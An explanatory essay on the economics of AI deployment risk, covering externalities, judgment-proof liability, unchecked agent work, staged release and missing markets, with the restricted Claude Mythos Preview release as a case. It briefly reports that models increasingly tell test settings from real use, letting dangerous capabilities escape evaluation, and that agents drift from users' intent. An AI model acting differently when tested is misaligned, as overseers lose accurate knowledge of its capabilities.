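# Whether profit-maximising AI developers take more deployment risk than society should want

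## What it means for a developer to take too much risk

Companies that build advanced AI systems decide when to release them, to whom, and with what safeguards. Each decision changes the chance that a system causes harm through criminal misuse, a malfunction, or a fault that spreads through the many products that depend on it. Economists ask whether a developer that cares only about profit accepts a higher chance of harm than would be best for everyone affected. Scholars of corporate governance ask whether the same company would do better if its managers also had to give weight to workers, customers and the public.

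Both questions concern deployment risk, meaning the probability and size of the harm that follows from releasing or using an AI system at a given time with given safeguards. Economists call this kind of risk endogenous because the developer's own choices affect its probability, whereas a crop insurer cannot affect the weather. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends heavily on the people who build the technology and the societies that govern it. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

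### How a developer changes the odds

A developer with a finished model can release it at once. Revenue and benefits to users then start early, but the developer learns of some faults only from the damage they do. It can instead test for longer, and repair or withdraw the model if a danger turns up. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous capability before release. It adds that a company which delays for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious rival. A developer can also restrict access to a small group of users, or spend more on safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model.

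In a recent case of restricted access, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic claimed that the model was so capable in cybersecurity research that the software industry needed time to prepare; it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to a consortium named Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes the consortium's task as repairing existing code before attackers had similar tools, and lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among its members, along with more than 40 other organisations.

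The restriction gave defenders a head start, but ordinary customers went without the model. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes his estimate that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He offered the estimate in defence of Anthropic's record.

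Withholding a model from the public does not eliminate the risk, because the developer's own staff still use it, as Anthropic told the news site Axios, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. A restriction also does not prove that the developer sacrificed anything. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a theoretical paper on the release of AI models, observes that controlled access protects subscription revenue, usage data and users' dependence on the developer, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

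### External harm, external benefit and the social optimum

An externality is an effect of a decision on other people that the decision-maker neither pays for nor gets paid for. External harm is the part of the harm that the developer neither suffers nor compensates. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that enables someone to create intimate images of a person without consent. The harm to the victim is not included in the cost of developing the product. External benefit is the part of the benefit that the developer does not capture as profit. For example, a customer who pays $20 a month for a service worth $100 a month to her gains $80 a month, which economists call consumer surplus.

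A developer takes too much risk if its deployment risk is higher than at the social optimum, the choice that maximises total benefit minus total cost for everyone affected, including shareholders. This standard is hard to apply because someone must put a figure on harms as different as a data breach and a mass-casualty attack. It also ignores who gains and who loses, so a release can be socially optimal and still unfair to the bystanders who get hurt.

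Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) combine these elements in a small model in *AI Safety and Competition*. A single developer owns a system that is unsafe with probability λ. It can release the system now, test it for one period and release it in the next if no danger appears, or never release it. A safe system earns the developer a profit of 1 per period and gives customers a surplus of C. An unsafe system causes total harm D when released. The developer pays L of that and then withdraws the system. External benefit is therefore C and external harm is D − L. The test detects an unsafe system with probability β and never flags a safe one.

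If both periods count equally, the expected values are as follows:

- Releasing now is worth 2(1 − λ) − λL to the developer and 2(1 − λ)(1 + C) − λD to everyone together.
- Testing first is worth (1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L to the developer and (1 − λ)(1 + C) − λ(1 − β)D to everyone together.

Some invented numbers make the comparison easier to see. Let profit be $1 billion a period, consumer surplus $2 billion, total harm $100 billion and the developer's share of that harm $20 billion, and let the test catch 80% of unsafe systems. Never releasing is worth zero. The other expected values, in billions of dollars, are:

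| Chance that the system is unsafe | Developer: release now | Developer: test first | Everyone: release now | Everyone: test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.56 | 0.90 | 3.88 | 2.54 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.85 |
| 15% | −1.30 | 0.25 | −9.90 | −0.45 |

If the system has a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion loss, immediate release is best for society as a whole. Testing would avoid an expected loss of $1.6 billion, but the delay would forfeit $2.9 billion in profit and consumer surplus. At 5%, the developer does slightly better by releasing immediately, but society would do better if the developer tested first. At 15%, the system should stay off the market, but the developer would test it and release it if the test found nothing.

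The social optimum therefore includes some risk. Even in the 5% case, where testing is the right choice, a 1% chance remains that an unsafe system passes the test and reaches the public. Models of staged release also account for the benefits lost by waiting. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies how long a laboratory should let defenders use a model before attackers can get it, and finds that the best head start balances the protection gained against the benefits lost by releasing later. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank that repairs its software while an attacker looks for a way in. The more valuable wide access is, the stronger the case for a short head start or none.

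External harm leads a developer to release too early, but external benefit can lead it to wait too long, because the developer ignores what its customers lose during the delay.

### The last dollar of safety spending

Spending on safeguards is a matter of degree, so the comparison turns on the last dollar. Let p(s) be the probability of harm when the developer spends s on safety, and suppose that each further dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The developer minimises its own total cost, s + p(s)L, and stops where

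−p′(s) · L = 1,

that is, where the last dollar of safety spending saves it exactly one dollar of expected loss. Everyone together stands to lose D, so the social condition is

−p′(s) · D = 1,

where the last dollar saves one dollar of expected loss to all. As long as L is smaller than D, the developer stops too soon.

Suppose that an accident would cost society $10 billion, of which the developer would bear $1 billion, that its probability starts at 20%, and that every $35 million spent on safeguards halves that probability. The developer will spend about $70 million and leave a probability of 5%. At that point, spending another $1 million would lower the probability by about a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth $1 million to the developer and $10 million to society. The social optimum is to spend about $186 million and leave a probability of about 0.5%. When safeguards work in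 this way, a developer that bears a tenth of the harm leaves the probability ten times higher than is optimal for society.

These formulas count only the harm, but a fuller condition also counts the gains that depend on a good outcome. *Who owns this firm?* (Magill, Quinzii and Rochet, 2012) studies a firm whose investment raises the chance that its production goes well. Shareholders want the firm to invest until the last dollar adds a dollar to expected profit, whereas the social optimum requires it to invest until the last dollar adds a dollar to the expected sum of profit, consumer surplus and worker surplus (what workers earn beyond the least they would accept).

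### Why profit-seeking is efficient in the textbook economy

Many economists presume that a firm serves the public by maximising profit. The formal basis is a model that Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu developed in the 1950s. In their economy, people trade promises to deliver goods under particular conditions. For example, a tonne of wheat to be delivered in September if the summer is dry has one price, and a tonne to be delivered if it is wet has another. Anyone who fears a dry summer can buy protection, and a farmer deciding what to plant can see from these prices what grain is worth in each kind of weather. A firm's revenue then reflects what its output is worth to buyers in every circumstance, and its costs reflect what its inputs would be worth elsewhere. Profit therefore measures the firm's net contribution. When firms maximise it, the outcome is Pareto optimal, which means that no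 one could gain from a different plan without someone else losing.

The result needs several assumptions, and three of them matter most for AI.

Every risk must have a price. Economists call markets complete when people can trade or insure every risk and interest, and incomplete when they cannot. A hospital has no market where it can charge an AI developer for the chance that a new model helps someone attack its computers. Such markets would be hard to create, because traders can only write contracts on events that both sides can observe. Magill and colleagues give the example of a carmaker such as Toyota. Whether a new car has a defect may depend on which design occurs to an engineer or which test the company happens to run, and outsiders can see neither. The training and testing of an AI model are at least as hard for outsiders to observe. Bengio and colleagues point out that harms are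 difficult to trace to particular design choices, partly because developers do not publish full information about how they manage risk.

Each firm must be too small to move prices. When one wheat farm among thousands fails, the price of bread does not change and customers lose nothing. AI is far from meeting this condition, since a few models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and the success or failure of one model affects many people besides its owners.

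The textbook economy assumes that nature sets the probabilities, so a firm can prepare for a drought but cannot make one more likely. An AI developer, however, changes the odds of an accident. Magill and colleagues show that when a firm sets its own odds, maximising profit leads it to invest too little in making a good outcome likely. This holds if the firm is large enough for its success or failure to change prices and wages, and if some of the gain from success goes to customers or workers rather than to the owners.

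Arrow himself doubted that the model described real economies. Magill and colleagues quote his 1971 remark that many of the institutions it would require "are in fact lacking". When one of the model's assumptions fails, developers are no longer guaranteed to take the right amount of risk, but it remains to be shown whether they take too much or too little, and by how much.

### Three separate questions

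Shareholders own a company. Stakeholders are everyone with an interest in how it behaves, including workers, customers, suppliers and, in the broader sense of the word, the public. Milton Friedman, the best-known advocate of the shareholder view, wrote in 1970 that the only social responsibility of business was to increase its profits. On this view, managers should maximise shareholder value, which is the market value of the firm to its owners minus what they invest. The opposing stakeholder view has long had more support in Germany, France and Japan. Economists have formalised it using stakeholder value, which is profit plus the gains of the firm's customers and workers, each with a stated weight.

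The two camps in the debate about AI often treat three separate questions as one. One is whether developers take more risk than is socially optimal at all. In the worked example of early release the developer did, but if its liability were $50 billion instead of $20 billion, it would be too cautious. It would test a system with a 3% chance of being unsafe even though society as a whole would gain more from immediate release. Visible caution does not rule out excessive risk, however. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that exposes itself to cyber attacks by using AI, and finds that it may deploy less than it would in a world without risk and still deploy more than is socially optimal.

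Excessive risk can have different causes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) emphasises liability, because firms that pay little for failures spend little on checking their systems. Choi and colleagues find that rivalry can lead developers to release systems too early, even when a single developer facing the same division of harms and benefits would choose well. Stricter liability directly addresses the lack of spending on checks, but may leave much of the early release caused by rivalry in place.

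Whether a different corporate objective would solve the problem depends on what causes it. Stakeholder value, as economists usually define it, includes value to customers and workers. But a criminal might use an AI tool to empty the bank account of someone who is neither, and a developer that fully adopted this objective could still ignore her loss.

Not all leading developers are plain profit-maximisers in law. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Amodei says it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. "Profit-maximising" is therefore a benchmark, not a description of any particular company. We still need the benchmark to judge a claim like Amodei's, because a developer that cared only about profit would also have held Mythos back if it had expected to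 pay for enough of the damage from releasing it.

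## The case for excessive risk: harm that developers do not pay for

A developer pays for the damage its system does only if the victims discover the cause, prove it in court and collect compensation. If any of these steps fails, the loss is external harm, which a profit-maximising developer ignores even if its managers are well informed and obey the law.

Bengio and colleagues argue that private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A scam tool that costs a million people $50 each does $50 million of damage, but hardly anyone would go to court over $50. If a fault surfaces ten years after release, the company may no longer exist. Harm is hard to trace because the developer that trained the model shares responsibility with the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed the application and the person who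 used it. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision, make blame even harder to assign.

Bengio and colleagues write that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between companies' incentives and the socially optimal effort, but they do not estimate its size. Companies evidently have some reason to protect outsiders. Twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these cover biological weapons, whose victims would mostly be neither customers nor staff. Victims can also sue under existing tort and contract law. We need to know how much a developer can lose to estimate the remaining gap.

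### Harms larger than the firm

A victim who wins in court cannot collect more than the defendant owns. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay in full "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. He loses $30,000 whether the court awards $30,000 or $100,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on how careful he is.

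Shavell's model applies the previous section's reasoning about the last dollar of safety spending. Under strict liability, an injurer owes damages for any accident it causes, however careful it was. If it cares only about average outcomes and its assets A are smaller than the harm, it counts only A of the harm when deciding how much care to take. It therefore takes less care the fewer assets it has, and none if it has few enough.

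Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI disaster would cost society $1 trillion, that the developer has assets of $100 billion, and that a safety measure would cut the probability of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth $1 billion to society (0.1% of $1 trillion) but only $100 million to the developer (0.1% of $100 billion). If it costs $300 million, society should want it, but the developer will not buy it. If victims also have only a one-in-five chance of proving their case, the measure's value to the developer falls to $20 million.

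Developers have even less incentive to invest in measures that limit the size of a disaster. Suppose a disaster has a 1% probability and a better emergency shutdown would cut the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion. Society would gain $5 billion in expectation, but the developer would gain nothing because it would go bankrupt either way.

Shavell separates the choice of how much care to take from the choice of whether to engage in the activity. His example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The company may invest too little in the plant's safety, and it may also build the plant when it should not. An AI developer's safeguards correspond to the first choice and its release decision to the second. In the trillion-dollar example, releasing a model with a 1% chance of disaster costs society $10 billion in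 expectation and the developer $1 billion. If release would bring in $2 billion, and customers would gain less than $8 billion on top of that, the developer releases a model that society would be better off without.

The problem is milder under the negligence rule, where an injurer owes damages only if it took less than due care. In the previous section's example, the probability of a $10 billion accident starts at 20% and halves with every $35 million spent on safety, and the socially optimal spending is $186 million. Under strict liability, a developer with assets of $4 billion would spend about $140 million and expect to pay another $50 million in damages, leaving a 1.3% probability of an accident. If a court sets due care at $186 million, the same developer saves about $4 million by complying, because it then owes no damages, and the probability falls to 0.5%. A developer with only $1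 billion would still ignore the standard, since its cheapest plan costs about $120 million, including expected damages, which is less than the $186 million needed to comply.

Relying on the negligence rule for AI would be a mistake. A court must first decide what due care was, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. The rule also leaves the release decision distorted, however rich the developer is, because a developer that took due care pays nothing for the harm that remains. The ranking of negligence above strict liability also depends on Shavell's assumption that care costs effort rather than money. Safety testing and protection against theft mostly cost money, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money.

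Insurance could in principle close the gap, but firms have less reason to buy it the further their assets fall short of the harm they could cause. If Shavell's injurer insured himself for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. An injurer that is indifferent to risk and lacks the assets to pay for the full harm therefore buys no insurance. One that dislikes risk buys it only if it has enough assets to protect. Once a firm is insured, how much care it takes depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can check whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but it may not be able to tell how well the company trains its operators, in which case insurance weakens the company's motive to train them.

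Governments can require firms to carry insurance or hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules can improve firms' decisions about whether to engage in a risky activity and how much care to take, but may also shut out firms with few assets whose activity would benefit society. In AI, any firms shut out would mainly be start-ups.

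The judgment-proof argument requires little more than a harm that exceeds A, the most the developer can lose. It does not apply to a $50 million data breach at a company worth $100 billion. A includes the future profits a developer would lose if it failed, as well as the assets on its balance sheet. For catastrophic harm, the developer's incentive to take care stops growing once the loss reaches A, even if the full harm is larger.

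### Work that nobody checks

Shavell's injurer knows the odds it faces, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes firms that use AI agents without checking whether the results are sound, because checking is too expensive. Many of these firms would be a developer's customers, but a developer that sells agents or uses them in its own research faces the same choice.

The model ranks tasks by how hard they are to automate, from i = 0 to i = 1. Automating task i costs i/K, where K stands for computing power and accumulated knowledge. A firm gives the task to an agent when this cost is below the human wage w. Checking the result costs w·t/S, where t is the time it takes for an error to show and S is the stock of human experience. The firm checks only when this is below its budget for verification, B. It follows that people check a task only if

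t < B · S / w.

A person can check a chat reply or a short piece of code within seconds. A flaw in a long-running project may take years to appear, and past some point no one pays to look for it. Automation keeps getting cheaper as computing power grows, but checking depends on experienced people, whose number grows slowly if at all. The paper therefore predicts a growing set of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, which it calls the runaway risk zone.

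The resulting external harm is

X = (1 − τ)(1 − v)L,

where L is the volume of work that agents do, v is the share that people reliably check, and τ measures how far the agents act as intended, from 0 to 1. Suppose that agents do 1,000 units of work, that τ is 0.9 and that people check 60%. X is then 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 units of work that looks right on the firm's own measures but is not what anyone wanted. If the firm doubles its use of agents and nothing else changes, X doubles to 80.

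Weaker liability lowers the budget B. If B halves, the longest delay at which checking is still worthwhile also halves, say from two years to one. If the checked share falls from 60% to 40% as a result, X rises from 40 to 60 even if the use of agents does not grow. The errors that go unexamined are the slow ones, which Bengio and colleagues also identify as those companies have less incentive to prevent.

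Two further processes make the problem worse over time. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, so when agents take over that work, fewer people gain the experience to check agents later, and S falls. No single firm has much reason to train experts for the whole economy. As the gap between what agents can do and what people can check widens, the agents' behaviour also drifts further from what their users intended. Using AI as a cheap way to check AI is risky, according to the paper, because the checker may miss the same errors as the system it checks. The measured share of checked work then rises even though the real quality falls.

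The conclusion that firms find it "privately rational" to deploy unchecked agents depends on who bears the harm from errors. The core model takes B as given rather than deriving it from the firm's own losses. If bad output mostly hurts the firm that used it, the firm will learn to check, and any excess risk is a temporary mistake. Zillow, one of the paper's precedents, fits this reading better than the paper's conclusion, because the American property company bore the losses itself when its pricing algorithm overvalued houses. The Flash Crash of 2010, when interacting trading algorithms drained American stock markets of buyers within minutes, is a better example of external harm, because traders who had nothing to do with the algorithms were trading in the same market.

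The paper proposes limiting unchecked work directly. If society tolerates at most 40 units of X, the firm in the example may use up to 1,000 units of agent work. If the firm raises the checked share to 80%, it may use up to 2,000. The rule rewards verification without anyone having to estimate damages after an accident, but someone outside the firm must be able to measure τ and v.

### Release, testing and disagreement about harm

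Neither model covers how a developer should learn about a risk that nobody yet understands. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build their model around this question. A single developer has finished an algorithm and faces N identical households. Each user gains u from the algorithm, minus any harm it does to them personally, such as manipulation. Users expect this harm, so it lowers the price they will pay. Each additional user also imposes some harm on every household, for example through fraud or political polarisation. The developer suffers at most as much of this external harm as one household does and, without regulation, pays for none of the rest.

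When a release cannot be taken back, the developer releases if the price exceeds the harm it expects to suffer itself. But society should want the release only if the price exceeds the total expected harm to the developer and all N households.

As an invented example, 100 million households are each willing to pay $200 for a licence. The algorithm has a 1% chance of being harmful, in which case each licence does $30,000 of damage spread across the population. The expected harm per licence is $300, of which the developer bears a tiny fraction of a cent. The developer sells to every household and earns $20 billion. The expected net loss to society is $100 per licence, or $10 billion in all, so the release should not happen.

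An algorithm that society should ban if release is final may be worth testing if the developer can withdraw it later. Suppose that a trial with 10,000 users would reveal for certain whether the algorithm is harmful. The trial has an expected cost to society of about $1 million, and there is a 99% chance that the algorithm proves safe and brings gains of $20 billion. Society should run the trial, which Guerreiro and colleagues call beta testing, and then probably approve the algorithm.

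In their full model a trial may teach nothing. The chance that m users produce an answer is (m/k)^a, where k is the number of users that guarantees one and a lies between 0 and 1. With a at one half, a quarter of k gives a 50% chance. The best number of users for the trial, up to a limit of k, is

m = k · (a · R · N/k)^(1/(1 − a)),

where R is the expected future gain from learning divided by the present net cost of one more trial user. The developer's R is too high for two reasons. It ignores most of the harm that the trial does to outsiders, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that it is more optimistic than society about what the trial will show. The error can be large: with a at one half, a developer whose R is twice society's wants a trial four times as big. If its own exposure to the harm is small enough, it skips the trial and sells to everyone at once.

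The paper presents Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, as beta testing of this kind. The example fits only loosely, because the project's stated purpose was to give defenders a head start.

The gap widens if users do not notice how an algorithm harms them. Guerreiro and colleagues mention early experimental evidence that relying on language models may weaken memory and engagement. Users who ignore such effects pay the full u for a licence, so the developer no longer loses revenue when its product harms them, and their loss becomes part of the external harm.

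### Why liability and taxes fall short

The obvious remedy is to make the developer pay for the damage. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this works when the developer and society hold the same beliefs and the developer can pay. If the charge equals the realised harm to households, the developer's expected profit becomes society's expected net gain, so every decision the developer makes about testing and release is optimal for society. The following table applies their argument to the irreversible-release example.

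| Rule | Developer expects to pay, per licence | Developer's expected profit, per licence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | about $0 | $200 | Release |
| Full liability, shared beliefs | $300 | −$100 | No release |
| Full liability, developer thinks harm a third as likely | $100 | $100 | Release |
| Liability capped at revenue, shared beliefs | $2 | $198 | Release |

The third row shows the effect of disagreement. The developer is willing to pay for every dollar of damage and still releases, because it does not expect the damage to happen. A developer that cared about every household as much as about its shareholders would make the same mistake. The fourth row shows the judgment-proof problem again. If the disaster happens, the developer pays out its $200 of revenue per licence, and the public bears the other $29,800.

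A regulator could instead charge the expected harm in advance, when the developer still has the revenue to pay. If there is a trial, however, the right tax must correct for what the developer believes about present harm and about the value of the trial's results. The regulator cannot observe these beliefs. If it asks, developers will overstate their worry, because more worried developers pay a lower tax.

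This failure is narrower than the paper's summary suggests. Once the trial is over, a simple tax works even if the regulator knows nothing about the developer's beliefs. The tax is zero if the algorithm benefits society and takes all the revenue if it does not. A tax that takes all the revenue can also stop a harmful, irreversible release. The simple tax fails only in setting the size of the trial, because a single rate per licence has to suit developers with different beliefs. An appendix shows that if the tax can take any form, confiscating revenue whenever the trial differs from the approved size gives the optimal result, although such a tax is hard to distinguish from a permit.

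Guerreiro and colleagues propose such a permit. In the first stage, the regulator allows full release if expected benefits exceed expected harm to everyone, and otherwise limits the developer to a trial of the socially optimal size. In the second stage, it uses the trial's results to approve wider release or order a withdrawal. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants to sell at least the socially optimal amount and so sells up to the limit. The rule also works under limited liability, since it does not depend on collecting money afterwards.

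### Which assumptions carry the result

An unregulated developer takes too much risk in the model because it does not pay for the harm it causes others, and this would hold even if everyone agreed on the odds. The size of the excess, however, reflects an extreme starting point in which the developer has no liability at all. The model also excludes the main reason a developer might release too little. The developer charges each user exactly what the algorithm is worth to them, so customers keep no surplus and the developer takes every benefit of an earlier release into account. A permit can only restrict release, so it would not correct excessive caution.

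The claim that approval achieves the social optimum also requires the algorithm to exist already. In the earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) let the developer choose how far to go beyond existing technology, and uncertainty about harm grows with that distance. Testing and approval then don't guarantee an efficient outcome, because the developer may build something more or less ambitious than society would want. The assumption that developers choose this distance seems more realistic for companies that decide each year how large an advance to attempt.

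A trial's usefulness also depends on what it can reveal. If the danger is that one user in several million will try to build a weapon, a small group of vetted testers will probably not include that person. A reliable test may then need nearly the whole population, so a small trial would reveal little. A trial is also useful only if the developer can reverse the release, which is impossible once it has published the model's weights, the numerical values that anyone can then copy and run.

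The permit is hardest to defend when the regulator knows less than the developer. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so the developer is wrong by definition whenever the two disagree. But suppose the optimistic developer in the table is right and the expected harm is $100 per licence. If the regulator puts it at $300 and bans the release, society loses $10 billion, as much as the harmful release would have cost in the original example.

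A trial reduces this problem if both sides learn from it. In the model they do, because the results are public. In practice the developer holds most of the information. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to outsiders, and that policymakers have limited access to evidence on how developers test their models. A regulator that relies on the developer's account of a trial may approve a dangerous model or block a safe one.

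Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability for realised harm works well when developers know much more than regulators, both broadly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce damages. They suggest that the American reliance on lawsuits fits these conditions, and that the European Union's bans and supervised trials fit deeper disagreement. But a developer that knows more than regulators may still be unable to pay for the harm it causes. With $100 billion of assets, it could cover a $50 billion accident but only a tenth of a trillion-dollar one.

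## Missing markets for risks that firms create themselves

A firm can take too much risk even if it harms no outsider and could pay all its debts, because its customers and workers also lose when it fails. Magill, Quinzii and Rochet prove this in *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation* (2015) for a firm that does not abuse its market power, in an economy where anyone can trade claims on the firm's success or failure.

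### The seller in the desert town

One seller supplies a small desert town with fresh produce. The same quantity arrives every day, already paid for, and the seller can sell it unless the heat spoils it. Better refrigeration raises π, the probability that the produce survives. Each further improvement costs more than the one before, and no amount of spending can raise π to 1.

Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Let the daily supply be one unit, and let a quantity c be worth u(c) = 2√c to the town, in thousands of dollars. The market price equals the value of the last bit sold, which is 1. The seller therefore earns $1,000 on a normal day from produce worth $2,000 to the town, and customers keep the other $1,000 as consumer surplus. Suppose that the marginal cost of reliability is 0.1π/(1 − π). The seller buys refrigeration until

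0.1π/(1 − π) = 1, which gives π = 10/11,

whereas total welfare is highest where

0.1π/(1 − π) = 2, which gives π = 20/21.

The seller accepts a 9.1% chance of failure, although 4.8% would be best. Reaching 4.8% would raise the cost of refrigeration from about $149 a day to about $209. The extra $60 would produce about $87 of expected value, but half would go to customers, so the seller would earn only about $43 and chooses not to spend the money.

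The gap depends on how much of the product's value the firm captures. If the firm could collect $1,800 of the $2,000, it would accept a 5.3% chance of failure, close to the best level. If it collected only $200, it would accept 33%.

### The two-outcome model

In the town example, a firm has nothing to sell on a bad day. The full model adds workers and allows a firm to produce less, rather than nothing, when things go wrong. The firm first spends γ(π) to obtain a good technology with probability π. It then hires workers and produces with whichever technology it has. An extra hour of work always yields more output with the good technology than with the bad one.

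Let W be total welfare, meaning the value of the output to customers minus the burden of the work on employees, and let R be the firm's profit. The subscripts g and b mark the good and bad outcomes. The best investment satisfies

δ(W_g − W_b) = γ′(π),

where δ converts future benefits into present ones and γ′(π) is the marginal cost of better odds. A profit-maximising firm instead stops where

δ(R_g − R_b) = γ′(π).

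Welfare is the sum of profit, consumer surplus and worker surplus. The conditions for maximising profit and welfare therefore agree only if customers and workers, taken together, do equally well in both outcomes. Proposition 1 of the paper shows that they do better in the good outcome, so the firm always invests too little in reaching it.

To prove this, Magill and colleagues imagine turning the bad technology into the good one in tiny steps, with prices and wages adjusting after each step. At each step, the joint gain of customers and workers equals the fall in the price times the quantity sold, plus the rise in the wage times the hours worked. The price always falls, so customers gain. Workers may lose, because a more productive firm may need fewer hours, but customers always gain more than workers lose. Their joint gain is therefore positive over the whole change, so welfare must rise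 by more than profit.

Price changes also reduce the firm's loss from failure. Suppose that heat spoils only three quarters of the produce in the desert town. The remaining quarter sells at double the normal price, so the seller loses $500 of revenue while the town as a whole loses $1,000. The seller accepts a 16.7% chance of failure, compared with a best level of 9.1%. If customers needed the product so badly that scarcity more than doubled the firm's revenue per day, the firm would earn more from failure than from success, and the formula would give an investment of zero.

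Proposition 1 assumes that the firm takes prices as given once it starts producing. This assumption separates the problem from the familiar one of a monopolist that restricts output to charge more. If the firm uses its monopoly power, its investment is still generally at the wrong level, but proving that it is too low requires further assumptions about technology and demand.

### Which market is missing

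People in this model can insure themselves against the firm's failure, so a lack of insurance is not to blame. They can trade a bond, which pays the same in both outcomes, and shares in the firm, which pay more in the good one. By combining these two securities, they can get any pattern of payments across the two outcomes, so the financial markets are complete.

In the town, a bond might pay $1,000 every day, while all the shop's shares together pay $1,000 on a normal day and nothing when the produce spoils. Someone who buys the bond and sells the shares short receives $1,000 only when the produce spoils. At a 9.1% chance of spoilage, this protection costs about $91 a day, and its payout exactly replaces the consumer surplus that the town loses when the produce spoils.

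The trade does not change the chance of failure. If the seller installed the better refrigeration, the protection would cost $48 instead of $91, and the townspeople would keep the entire saving of $43. But they have no market in which to pay the seller to lower that chance. They could pool their money to buy the refrigeration, but each of them would gain just as much by letting the neighbours pay.

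"Missing markets" here means that people can trade on whether the firm succeeds, but no market prices the stake that customers and workers have in the firm's choice of odds. Magill, Quinzii and Rochet (2013), in *A Critique of Shareholder Value Maximization*, stress that risk-sharing cannot explain the inefficiency, because everyone in their model is indifferent to financial risk. The townspeople would gain nothing on average from buying the protection.

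More contracts would not help either. The 2013 critique proves that the economy would have no equilibrium even if people could trade contracts on every event inside the firm, as Arrow and Debreu's model requires.

The case where heat spoils three quarters of the produce shows why. With a contract for every internal event, the firm assumes that changing its own output won't change the price attached to each event. In events where the seller would currently fail, the price is double, so preventing a failure seems to earn it $1,500 for three quarters of a unit. In events where the seller would currently succeed, the price is normal, so allowing a failure seems to lose it only $750. Any equilibrium would have to be efficient, and at the efficient level of reliability, preventing one more failure costs $1,000. The seller therefore thinks it can profit either by spending $1,000 more to gain $1,500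 or by saving $1,000 and losing $750, so no level of spending satisfies it.

The underlying problem is therefore the firm's size. A firm whose success changes the market price cannot sensibly take that price as given, no matter how many contracts people trade.

### What insurance could pay after a global catastrophe

Uninsurable risk usually refers to a different problem, in which someone who dislikes risk must bear it alone, such as a farmer who cannot buy hail insurance. *The probability approach to general equilibrium with production* (Magill and Quinzii, 2009) combines the two problems. Its firm also chooses the probabilities of its outcomes, but according to the later critique, the people it affects are investors who dislike risk. The firm should then maximise its contribution to the expected social utility of output, which differs from the firm's market value. Market value counts every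 unit at the price of the last one, as the desert seller's revenue did. A firm that observes only prices can still construct an approximate criterion, which in the paper's examples leads to an investment close to the best one.

Insurance moves money from people who escaped a loss to people who did not, so when a catastrophe hits everyone, nobody is left to pay. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a loss of this kind, with households that can trade claims that pay only if it happens. If the loss has a 1% chance and would halve everyone's income, a dollar payable only after the disaster costs about two cents instead of one, because a dollar is worth twice as much to people who have half as much. At that price, households as a group have no net cover, because every buyer needs a seller who will be just as poor. The price rises as the disaster gets worse,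 and after human extinction no contract can pay anything.

AI could also hurt most people while total output grows, and there would then be money to compensate them. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) considers a sudden advance that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the share going to ordinary households, whose consumption falls by a quarter. To protect themselves, households would like to own the companies that gain. They can buy publicly traded AI stocks, but these are only a partial hedge because much of the wealth belongs to founders and early investors, or to companies that do not exist yet. With the paper's parameters, dividends on AI stocks more than triple after the advance, while those on other stocks rise by a fifth. Demand for the hedge pushes up the price of AI stocks today. This premium shrinks as the chance that the advance kills everyone rises, because nobody would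 be alive to receive the dividends.

AI agents wrote nearly all of this paper from Chen's outline, and his preface warns of errors. One is in the paper's most relevant claim, that households unable to hedge may block AI development that would benefit society. Chen says this claim is incorrect as written and holds only if the risk of extinction is left out. In that case, a missing market of the usual kind could lead to too little AI development rather than too much.

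The paper also argues that governments could compensate households after such an advance, since explosive growth would cover even very wasteful transfers. A disaster that destroys output would leave no such surplus. The only useful spending against it is done beforehand, to make it less likely, and the markets in the desert town fail to reward that spending.

### Where the result fails

The underinvestment disappears if the firm captures all the value it creates. A desert seller who could charge each customer exactly what every tomato is worth to them would earn $2,000 a day and choose the best refrigeration. Magill and colleagues consider such perfect price discrimination rare. Guerreiro and colleagues assume it in their model of AI regulation, so this source of excessive risk does not arise in that model.

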